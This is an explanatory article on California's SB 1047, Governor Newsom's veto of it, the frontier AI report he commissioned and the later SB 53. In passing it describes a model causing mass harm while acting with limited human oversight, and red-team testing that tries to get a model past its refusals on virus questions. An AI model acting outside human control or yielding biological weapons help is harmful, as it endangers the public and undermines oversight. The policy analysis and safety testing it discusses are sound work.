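# From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53: Governor Newsom's objections, the California frontier AI report and the definition of catastrophic risk

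## What did SB 1047 propose, and what followed its veto?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other disasters of that scale. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later and asked three experts to advise the state on what to do instead. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California, so a state law there reaches much of the industry.

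### Frontier models and training compute

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that it can serve many purposes, from translation to programming. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines it as a model with broad training data, general output, and adaptability to a wide range of tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 as examples from March 2025, but newer models have long since overtaken all three.

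Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on additional data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and fine-tuning, usually expressed in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers use this measure because frontier models have generally taken the most compute to train.

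Both California bills set their threshold at a total of 10^26 operations, although the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) wrongly describes it as operations "per second". SB 1047 uses speed only to define a computing cluster, which must be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that speed, running at full capacity, would take 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the threshold. Real clusters never run at full capacity, so reaching it would take longer in practice.

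### The bill as the legislature passed it

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between March and August 2024, so a summary from the middle of that year can describe provisions that later changed. The June text, for instance, had a five-member board and a separate Frontier Model Division, but by August the board had nine members and the division was gone. The Governor received the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

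SB 1047's duties would have applied to "covered models", those whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began.

Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, created a new covered model and took on a developer's duties for it. Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", a category that also included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. Many of the original developer's duties extended to these derivatives. Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million, though it is unclear whether the drafters intended this. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency, part of the state executive,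 was to update both compute thresholds by regulation. The dollar thresholds were to stay in the statute and rise with inflation.

Many of SB 1047's requirements applied before training began. A developer had to protect the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training run and to every copy and derivative under its control. The definition excluded copies that other people had downloaded. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

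SB 1047 would also have required the developer to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's protections, its tests for whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following them. Senior staff would be responsible for compliance, and the developer would have to review the protocol every year, publish a redacted copy, and give the Attorney General the full text on request.

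More duties applied before release, and before any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer had to:

- assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm;
- keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the procedure;
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place;
- take reasonable care that people could trace the model's actions, and any resulting critical harm, back to it.

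If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after these steps, the developer could not release the model or use it internally, since the ban covered the same uses as the assessment. This was the only point at which the bill could stop a product outright. The developer judged the risk itself and could be sued if it judged poorly, but no state official had to approve a release in advance.

SB 1047 would have required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The developer would also have had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any safety incident, such as the theft of model weights or a model acting unprompted, that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

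Some of the bill's provisions went beyond the developers' own models. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to cut them off. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research.

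The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. The Governor was to appoint five members: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and infrastructure cybersecurity. The Speaker of the Assembly was to appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee was to fill the last two seats. The agency was to write the compute thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance, none of which could take effect without the Board's approval. The bill gave the Board no power to license models or sue anyone.

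The bill left lawsuits to the Attorney General, who could seek remedies including damages, court orders and civil penalties tied to the cost of the training compute. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. A developer whose protocol was weaker than its rivals' would therefore have faced a legal risk even if it had followed that protocol fully.

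### What counted as critical harm

Nearly every duty in the bill depended on the term "critical harm". The California Legislature defined four kinds, and in each the covered model or a derivative had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it:

1. Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties as the result.
2. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure lead to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The model must have conducted the attacks or supplied precise instructions for them.
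3. A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Its conduct must result in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. It must also be conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it, and specifically a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
4. Other grave harms to public safety and security occur that are of comparable severity.

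SB 1047 did not define "mass casualties". The text left unclear whether ten deaths were enough, and SB 53 later set a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The $500 million figure applied only to the second and third kinds of harm. A biological attack that killed few people but wrecked an industry could have qualified only under the fourth, an open-ended clause whose limits a court would have had to set.

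The second kind of harm mostly concerned people misusing a model, and it required "precise" instructions, so general advice about hacking would not have qualified. The third kind concerned the model's own conduct. Crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, and courts have no settled way of finding one in a machine. The drafters avoided that question by asking whether the same conduct would be a crime if a human had done it.

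The bill excluded three kinds of harm from the term. The first was harm from information a model provided that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. The second was harm caused by a model working together with other software, unless the model had contributed materially to the software's ability to cause it. The third was harm that did not come from the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model.

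### The veto and the commission

An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, but a fight followed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) names three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. Both sides had grown by September. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* lists Elon Musk and prominent AI researchers among the supporters, and Meta, OpenAI and Representative Nancy Pelosi among the opponents.

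In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out models by size and cost rather than by the risks of their actual use. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of powerful companies. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in both houses, but that would have been unusual.

The press release of the same day, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), contains two other decisions. Newsom signed SB 896, under which the state's Office of Emergency Services had to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. He also asked three people to help the state develop "workable guardrails", starting from an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, in other words a study of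 where their capabilities and risks were heading. The three were:

- Fei-Fei Li, co-director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence;
- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court;
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of UC Berkeley's college for computing and data science.

They became the co-leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In the group's *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024), they promised a draft in the first quarter of 2025, a round of public comment, and a final report by summer, and they kept to that schedule.

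Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, rather than the co-leads, were the lead writers. They worked with five senior advisers and a writing and editing group of thirteen. Including the co-leads, there were 23 authors, who all listed a university or the Carnegie Endowment as an affiliation. None listed an AI company. They wrote as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Helen Toner of Georgetown University. Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any particular bill. They also left out large subjects such as AI's effect on jobs and the environmental impact of data centers, because they understood the Governor's request to be about frontier models.

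### From the veto to SB 53

Work on the report and on the new bill overlapped for months. The dates of SB 53's passage come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and commissions the report |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March 2025 | The Working Group releases its draft report |
| 28 May 2025 | The Senate passes SB 53, 37–0 |
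| 17 June 2025 | The Working Group publishes the final report |
| 8 and 17 July 2025 | The Assembly amends SB 53 |
| 2 and 5 September 2025 | The Assembly amends it again |
| 12–13 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7, and the Senate agrees to the changes, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The California Governor's Office's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) announced that the March draft of the frontier AI report was open for comment. The final version appeared while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and the Governor's Office's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented it as part of California's response.

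MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the early SB 53 as largely a whistleblower bill for workers at AI laboratories, and reports some disappointment among safety advocates that it had no reporting or auditing rules. The Senate unanimously approved this early version in May, before SB 53 became a frontier safety bill like SB 1047.

On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Encode AI (2025), one of the co-sponsors, announced that Wiener was expanding SB 53 with provisions that drew on the Working Group's recommendations. The text shrank again over the rest of the summer. When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up the 5 September version on 11 September, its staff listed more than a dozen changes since July, most of them made to meet opponents' objections. Eight senators voted against the bill in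 September, but by then it was very different from the version that had passed without opposition in May.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as building on the recommendations of the California frontier AI report and includes a joint statement of support from Li, Cuéllar and Chayes. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country and described SB 1047 as the stricter version of the same law.

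## What did the veto message object to in SB 1047?

In his three-page veto message, Newsom objected to how SB 1047 decided which AI systems were dangerous enough to regulate. He left out much of what people had fought over in the bill. After a short summary of the bill, he never returned to its definition of critical harm, and he did not mention the mass-casualty test, the $500 million figure, the liability of developers who failed to take reasonable care, the audits, the shutdown requirement or the whistleblower rules.

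The most surprising omission from the veto message is liability, a dispute in which Newsom took neither side. According to Government Technology's *California Governor Signs AI Bill Around Election Misinformation*, Meta and the startup community had warned that they would stop building and using AI, or leave the state, if they faced liability for what other people did with their models. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, answered that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the judge-made law under which people sue for injuries. In their view, SB 1047 mostly spelled out how to meet that duty, though it also gave the state more power to enforce it.

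### What Newsom accepted

Despite the veto, Newsom agreed with Wiener on several points. He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. He wanted safety protocols, guardrails set in advance, and severe, enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that a state had no role in regulating national security risks. He added that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

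Those last points conflicted with the views of some of the bill's prominent opponents. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, law professor Pamela Samuelson's column in Communications of the ACM, recounts OpenAI's argument that national security risks were a matter for Congress. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José, also wanted federal rules.

The concessions are loosely worded, though. Newsom did not say who must adopt the safety protocols, or whether a statute should compel them. "Bad actors" could mean careless developers, whom SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue, or only criminals who misuse their models. Even so, the blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply, found the passage hard to reconcile with a veto, because the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow a safety protocol. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, more diplomatically,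 described mandatory safety policies, with some way of checking that companies follow them, as the core of the bill, and welcomed Newsom's support for such rules.

### Size and cost as a measure of danger

For Newsom, the key question was whether a model should be regulated because of its cost and training compute or because of its "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 used both. Compute and cost determined which developers had duties, and the ban on release then depended on the risk of the particular model. A developer could have released a model that cost $500 million to train if it posed no unreasonable risk.

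This order was practical because many of the bill's duties began before training, when nobody can test the model yet but the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. A rule based only on actual risk would have to start later or require every developer, even a student with a rented computer, to show that a model was safe. Newsom did not propose another way of choosing which models to examine.

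Still, compute is a crude measure of danger. The bill would have required a safety protocol, strong security and an annual audit for a harmless model just above the threshold, but no assessment for a dangerous one just below it. One small exception, found in the copy of the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have let employees of a covered developer report a dangerous model to the state even if it fell below the threshold.

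In September 2024, hardly any model exceeded the bill's threshold. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Regulating the Future* (2024), put the publicly available frontier models just below it and expected the next generation to cross it. In setting the threshold, legislators were therefore predicting which future models would be dangerous before anyone could test them.

### Smaller models and the "false sense of security"

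Newsom objected that a law focused on large models could give the public a "false sense of security". He wrote, "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", but gave no example of such a model.

Small models could gain dangerous capabilities through distillation, for example, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one so that it acquires some of the same abilities. Ashwinee Panda, in a comment reproduced by thezvi, called the veto message prescient on the grounds that dangerous capabilities would start to appear in small models as more people copied the leading laboratories' distillation methods.

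SB 1047 did have a gap for distilled models. Its definition of a covered model derivative included only copies of a covered model, and a distilled model is a new model with its own weights. If a distilled model cost less than $100 million to train, its developer would have had no duties under the bill. The developer of the large model it was distilled from would have had to plan for the possibility that someone would use the large model to create "another covered model" in a dangerous way, but not for the creation of smaller models. A court might still have found that the large model had materially enabled harm caused by the small one.

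But there is little sign that Newsom wanted the bill to cover more models, the obvious remedy if it covered too few. Government Technology reports that at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference in San Francisco on 17 September, twelve days before the veto, he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the open-source community and praised the narrower AI bills he was signing as "surgical". A lower threshold would have brought in more open-source developers and small companies.

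Critics of the veto challenged Newsom's objection to the bill's exemption for small models. Michael Cohen, another commentator in thezvi's post, pointed out that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any time that the bill did not go far enough, or could have started with large models and extended the law later. The journalist Kelsey Piper argued that there were good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, including keeping barriers low for startups. Nancy Pelosi thanked Newsom for helping small entrepreneurs and academics. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, found this funny because the exemption was meant as a proxy for exempting small companies, and Newsom's letter had called it a flaw.

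The "false sense of security" argument would also count against any law that deals with only part of a problem, including each of the AI bills Newsom signed that month, because any such law might leave people feeling safer than they are. A better version of the argument is that the bill was too weak even for the models it covered. The scientist and author Gary Marcus came close to this in KQED's *California Blinks*, calling the bill watered down and its value mainly symbolic. But he did not think this justified a veto, which he took as a signal to Silicon Valley companies that nobody would make them fix the chaos they caused.

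### High-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data

Newsom also objected that SB 1047 did not consider whether an AI system works in a high-risk environment, takes part in critical decisions or handles sensitive data. He said it instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. For example, according to a news report that thezvi quotes, small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while large ones may do only low-risk work such as customer service.

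The bill did ignore all this, but it also had no rules for particular functions. As Gibson Dunn explained, its duties fell on companies that developed covered models or supplied the computing power, not on companies that only used the models. A shop that ran its customer service on a covered model would have had nothing to file, though it might have paid a little more for the model if the developer passed on the cost of compliance.

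Deployment matters a great deal for harms such as blackouts, which a model working with little supervision inside a power station could cause but the same model drafting emails has no direct way to cause. It matters much less for biological weapons, because a person who wants help making one can put questions to an ordinary chatbot without installing the model in a high-risk environment or giving it sensitive data. thezvi made the broader argument that a sufficiently capable general model can serve almost any function once it is public, and that a developer that has released the weights for download has no control over how people use it. Newsom's three criteria suit privacy and discrimination better than most of the harms in SB 1047.

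Some defenders of the veto thought the law should hold users responsible rather than developers. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047 Could Lead to Safer AI Policies*, compared the bill to penalising carmakers for accidents involving their vehicles. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because carmakers are liable for defects in design and manufacture, and SB 1047 required AI developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that nobody would misuse a model.

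Dean Ball, a policy analyst who also supported the veto, was more worried about what this objection would lead to. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he warned that rules for "high-stakes" uses tend to grow until they cover nearly everything of value, just as "critical infrastructure" in American policy has come to include casinos and ballparks. Newsom's own executive order already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI, and Ball expected such paperwork to spread if lawmakers regulated uses instead of models.

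Newsom had not applied the deployment test consistently either. That September he signed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. According to thezvi, the law exempts a few categories, such as systems built only for national defence, but otherwise applies whether the system writes poems or reads medical scans. Posting a summary is a far lighter duty than those in SB 1047, so Newsom could reasonably have signed one bill and vetoed the other. But if that was his reason, his concern was the weight of the duties, and he could have objected to that directly.

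Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom's objections contradicted each other. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarized them as a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". A legal news report, JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024), likewise described Newsom as finding the bill both not broad enough and too sweeping.

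Both objections can be true, since a bad measure of danger can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, but they require different remedies. Addressing the objection about small models would mean imposing duties on more developers, while addressing the one about deployment would mean regulating the companies and agencies that use AI. A law that did both would have been much broader than SB 1047, and Samuel Hammond, also quoted by thezvi, predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting the narrow one.

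### "Demonstrable" and "hypothetical" risks

At Dreamforce, Newsom had expressed his doubts about the bill by asking, "What are the demonstrable risks of AI and what are the hypothetical risks?", according to Government Technology. He also warned that signing the wrong bills over a few years could have "a profound impact" on the state's competitiveness, Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reports. But the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he felt a deep responsibility to address some of the "more extreme concerns", which he said even the technology's strongest promoters shared.

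The word "hypothetical" does not appear in the veto message. Newsom used several other words for the risks he took seriously, and he applied them to different things:

| Newsom's words | What he applied them to |
|---|---|
| "actual risks" | What the state might evaluate in place of cost and compute |
| "real threats" | What the bill's approach was not the best protection against |
| "demonstrable risks" | The target of federal guidance on national security |
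| "specific, known risks" | The subject of more than a dozen AI bills he had just signed |
| "actual threats" | What a future law should guard against without needlessly holding AI back |

Newsom did not call the harms in SB 1047 imaginary in any of these phrases. The federal guidance came from the US AI Safety Institute and dealt with national security, which overlaps with the bill's concern about weapons and cyberattacks. He also listed threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that legislators had responded to that year.

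Most of the bills Newsom had signed were of another kind, though. The California Governor's Office listed laws on election deepfakes, digital replicas of performers, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and health insurers' use of AI. Several of these dealt with things people were already doing. SB 1047's opening findings described what future AI "may" make possible, so a preference for known risks counted against the bill even if Newsom believed the danger was real.

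Wiener rejected the distinction. He told KQED that people were already trying to cause the kinds of harm the bill covered, giving chemical weapons and attacks on the electric grid as examples. He was right, but these attempts do not show how much AI helps. The dispute is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what a search engine or textbook already made possible. SB 1047 partly allowed for this by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

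Newsom refused to wait for a catastrophe before acting, but others wanted a stricter test for regulation. Lofgren told him that AI rules should respond to demonstrated harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination, and that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill's technical requirements. Samuelson, who reports Lofgren's letter in Communications of the ACM, asked for evidence of "actual or imminent harms, not conjecture". Requiring such evidence is sensible for harms that start small and build up, because lawmakers can learn from the early cases, but it works badly for a harm whose first clear case might kill thousands of people.

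Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, raised the same worry in criticizing Newsom. In a statement published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Calvin said experts had warned that catastrophic threats might arrive quickly, so the veto was a "dangerous gamble" with public safety. The other two sponsors said less about the reasoning. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), the group's director, Teri Olle, blamed the technology industry's power and pointed to polls in favour of the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice said that safety and innovation were compatible.

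### The missing trajectory analysis

Newsom faulted SB 1047 for not drawing on an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it most naturally means measuring what successive models can do and estimating where the trend is heading. Such an analysis could give California evidence for legislation without waiting for a disaster. For instance, a test might show that each new model gives better help with a step in making a pathogen, long before anyone uses a model to make one.

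The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, interprets Newsom's demand in the veto as a way of handling the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late. Newsom did not use these terms himself.

In a press release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, since some of the leading minds in AI had helped write it. This defends the bill's empirical basis by citing credentials rather than evidence. The release also cites a survey in which 70% of AI researchers wanted the field to give safety a higher priority, and 73% had substantial or extreme concern about AI falling into the hands of dangerous groups. The survey measures opinions and does not track how AI capabilities are changing.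 The bill's own findings cited no studies.

Wiener could have made a stronger case. Kohler and Klaus quote a warning from Anthropic that its work with experts in biodefence and cybersecurity showed a trend towards serious misuse, perhaps within one to three years. This was a claim about a trajectory, although it was a company's summary of its own work. SB 1047 would also have produced more evidence of this kind, because it required developers to test covered models and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill could therefore have supplied some of the data for the analysis Newsom wanted before a law was passed.

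Newsom pointed to the US AI Safety Institute as an example of work rooted in science. Under the bill's text in AGORA, developers already had to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's audit rules and safety guidance had to be consistent with it.

It is also unclear how much a trajectory analysis could have settled. Geoffrey Hinton, who supported the bill, said in Wiener's press release that forty years earlier nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. If the field's pioneers were that far off, a forecast might not be worth waiting for. But it is easier to forecast a year or two ahead than forty, and a legislature that can amend its laws mostly needs short-term forecasts.

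### Whether the bill could keep pace

Newsom's remaining objection was that any effective law "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". His summary of the bill mentioned the Board of Frontier Models, but not its part in keeping the law up to date. Under the text in AGORA, the Government Operations Agency had to revise the compute thresholds every year, with the Board's approval. The revised thresholds had to reflect technological developments and cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The agency also had to update its audit rules and safety guidance every year. This flexibility was added late in the bill's development. The 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed letting a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

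The objection holds for the $100 million cost floor, which neither the agency nor the Board could lower, but not for the figure of 10^26 operations, which the state could have changed without a new law.

The effect would have grown with time, because computing power tends to get cheaper. The bill would have covered a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $120 million. If the price of compute then fell by half, the same training run would have cost $60 million, and the bill would not have covered the resulting model, even though it was equally capable and dangerous. Lowering the compute threshold would not have helped, because a model also had to meet the cost threshold. A small, specialised model that cost $5 million would have been excluded for the same reason.

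The cost floor protected startups, as its supporters wanted, but it also prevented the Board from acting on the possibility Newsom had raised. If he had objected only to the floor, he could have made a precise complaint and suggested an easy amendment.

### The best case for the veto

Newsom gave only one sentence to his most promising argument, that the strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were themselves "rapidly evolving". SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care before anyone had settled what careful AI development involves. A court would have judged each developer partly by comparing its protocol with those of its rivals, who were all still working this out. Kohler and Klaus report a similar criticism of the bill's audits, that they would lock in a young field's methods too early and attach liability to best practices that did not exist. Kohler and Klaus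 themselves thought independent audits could help good standards develop.

On this argument, the danger may be real, but the state should learn more about what works against it before making detailed duties binding. That reasoning does not depend on the point about small models or on the difference between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. Delay also meant losing less protection than it seemed, because few if any public models had crossed the threshold and the bill's penalties for harmful violations would not have applied until January 2026. Those penalties could reach 10% of a model's training cost for a first offence and 30% for later ones.

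A lack of agreement on best practice is a better reason to pass a smaller bill than to pass no bill. Developers can publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers without such agreement, and these measures help outsiders learn what current practice is. Wiener said he would have welcomed the Governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the bill, and told KQED that the Governor's office had not engaged with his office during the bill's passage. Ball, who thought SB 1047 had tried to do too much at once, suggested in Hyperdimensional that its supporters split it up and take up audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements one at a time.

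## What did the expert report accept as evidence of severe AI harm?

The Working Group of experts Newsom appointed (Bommasani and colleagues) accepted several kinds of evidence besides harm that had already happened. It counted scientific prediction, computer simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and comparison with the history of other technologies. By this standard, a legislature could have good evidence for a law against a disaster that no AI model had yet caused. But the group also called the evidence on the most severe harms inconclusive, which left open how strict such a law should be.

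### The evidence dilemma

The Working Group took the term "evidence dilemma", and the reasoning behind it, from Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Rules adopted early may be useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits may no longer be able to prevent the harm, especially if capabilities jump suddenly.

The case for early action is stronger when the possible harm is irreversible, as with an epidemic, and the rule is cheap and easy to repeal. A pointless reporting rule, for example, might waste a few years of paperwork before a legislature repeals it. The case is much weaker for expensive rules, and some rules are hard to remove once companies and agencies have organised themselves around them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work.

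The agreement between the California report and Bengio's is not independent confirmation. Four of the 96 experts in the group Bengio chaired (Rishi Bommasani, Deborah Raji, Percy Liang and Dawn Song) also worked on the California report, and Bengio reviewed its draft. But his group included people with very different views of AI, and it recorded where they disagreed.

### Evidence beyond observed harm

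Bommasani and colleagues defined evidence broadly, as systematic analysis that takes account of emerging science and of the setting in which people use a technology. For example, they pointed out that a knife on a playground poses a different risk from a knife elsewhere. They chose a broad definition because existing methods for testing models were, in their words, "nascent and ad hoc", and because nobody can run a randomised controlled trial on AI disasters. Medical regulators can often wait for such trials, in which researchers give a treatment to one group of patients and compare them with another.

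The report used nuclear weapons as its example of a harm that can be predicted reliably, since nobody needs to watch one explode to know that it would do enormous damage. This is a good argument against requiring an observed harm in every case, but a weaker argument that people can predict AI harms well. Physicists can calculate the force of a nuclear explosion from a theory they have tested in many other ways, but no comparable theory connects a model's test scores to the number of people it might help to kill.

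Adversarial testing can fill part of that gap. A tester might pose as a novice who wants to grow a dangerous virus, try many ways around the model's refusals, and ask a biologist to grade the answers. The tester observes the model's behavior but no actual harm, so someone still has to judge how much the answers would help an attacker.

The Working Group studied the early internet, as well as tobacco and fossil fuels, for historical comparison. In 1976 researchers warned that most operating systems were very difficult to secure, and they documented 339 computer crimes from a single year. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program meant only to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5–10% of them within a day, and he could not stop it. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that policymakers had responded to individual incidents while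 the insecure design became permanent.

The Morris case shows that early warnings can be right and that repairs get harder with time, but not how often such warnings are right. To judge that, the Working Group would also have needed to study technologies whose predicted disasters never came, and the warnings proved sound in all three of its main cases. The group did caution that no two situations match exactly, and some commenters on its draft complained that it neglected policy failures.

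This was a looser standard than the one Newsom had sometimes favoured. At Dreamforce he had contrasted "demonstrable" risks with "hypothetical" ones, whereas Bommasani and colleagues thought that good rules could address "scientifically validated or widely hypothesized harms". Including widely hypothesized harms is generous, because a widely held hypothesis can still be wrong.

The group also did not quite deliver the trajectory analysis that Newsom had requested. It reported that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year and the training data about 2.5-fold, but these figures measure inputs rather than capabilities. It said experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with partial evidence for each view. When the draft came out in March 2025, the Governor's Office described it as based on "an empirical,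 science-based analysis", without the word "trajectory" from the original request.

### Established and uncertain harms

Bommasani and colleagues took over three classes of risk from Bengio's report. Malicious use means that someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. In a malfunction, people with no bad intentions use a model as its developer intended, and it causes harm anyway. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and do not depend only on what a particular model can do. The group also sorted many of the risks by the strength of the evidence:

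| Class of risk | Clear and established evidence | Unclear but growing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material | Hacking, biological attacks |
| Malfunction | Unreliable answers, bias | Loss of control, in which a model acts harmfully outside a human overseer's direct control |
| Systemic | Privacy violations | Large-scale effects on jobs |

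Biological attacks, hacking and loss of control, all in the right-hand column, correspond roughly to the first three kinds of critical harm in SB 1047. If California had allowed laws only against established harms, it would have ruled out nearly everything SB 1047 was about. It could still have passed the laws on sexual deepfakes and abuse material that Newsom signed in the same month as the veto.

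Weaker evidence for a harm does not make it unlikely. According to Bommasani and colleagues, experts disagreed about what models could do and how much difference those abilities would make. For instance, a model that reasons well about biology might bring an attacker much closer to a weapon or hardly closer at all. Some thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

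### Marginal risk

The Working Group recommended that policymakers judge the uncertain risks by concentrating on marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what is already possible without it. A model's dangerous answer adds little risk if an attacker could quickly find the same answer through a web search.

Suppose that researchers give 200 people with basic scientific training a difficult but harmless laboratory problem. Half of them may use a search engine, and the other half may use a search engine and an AI model. If 5 people in the first group and 15 in the second solve the problem, the success rate with the model is 15%, but the model's own contribution is 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. If 15 people in each group solve it, the model has added nothing, however expert its answers look. (These numbers are invented, as are the ones below.)

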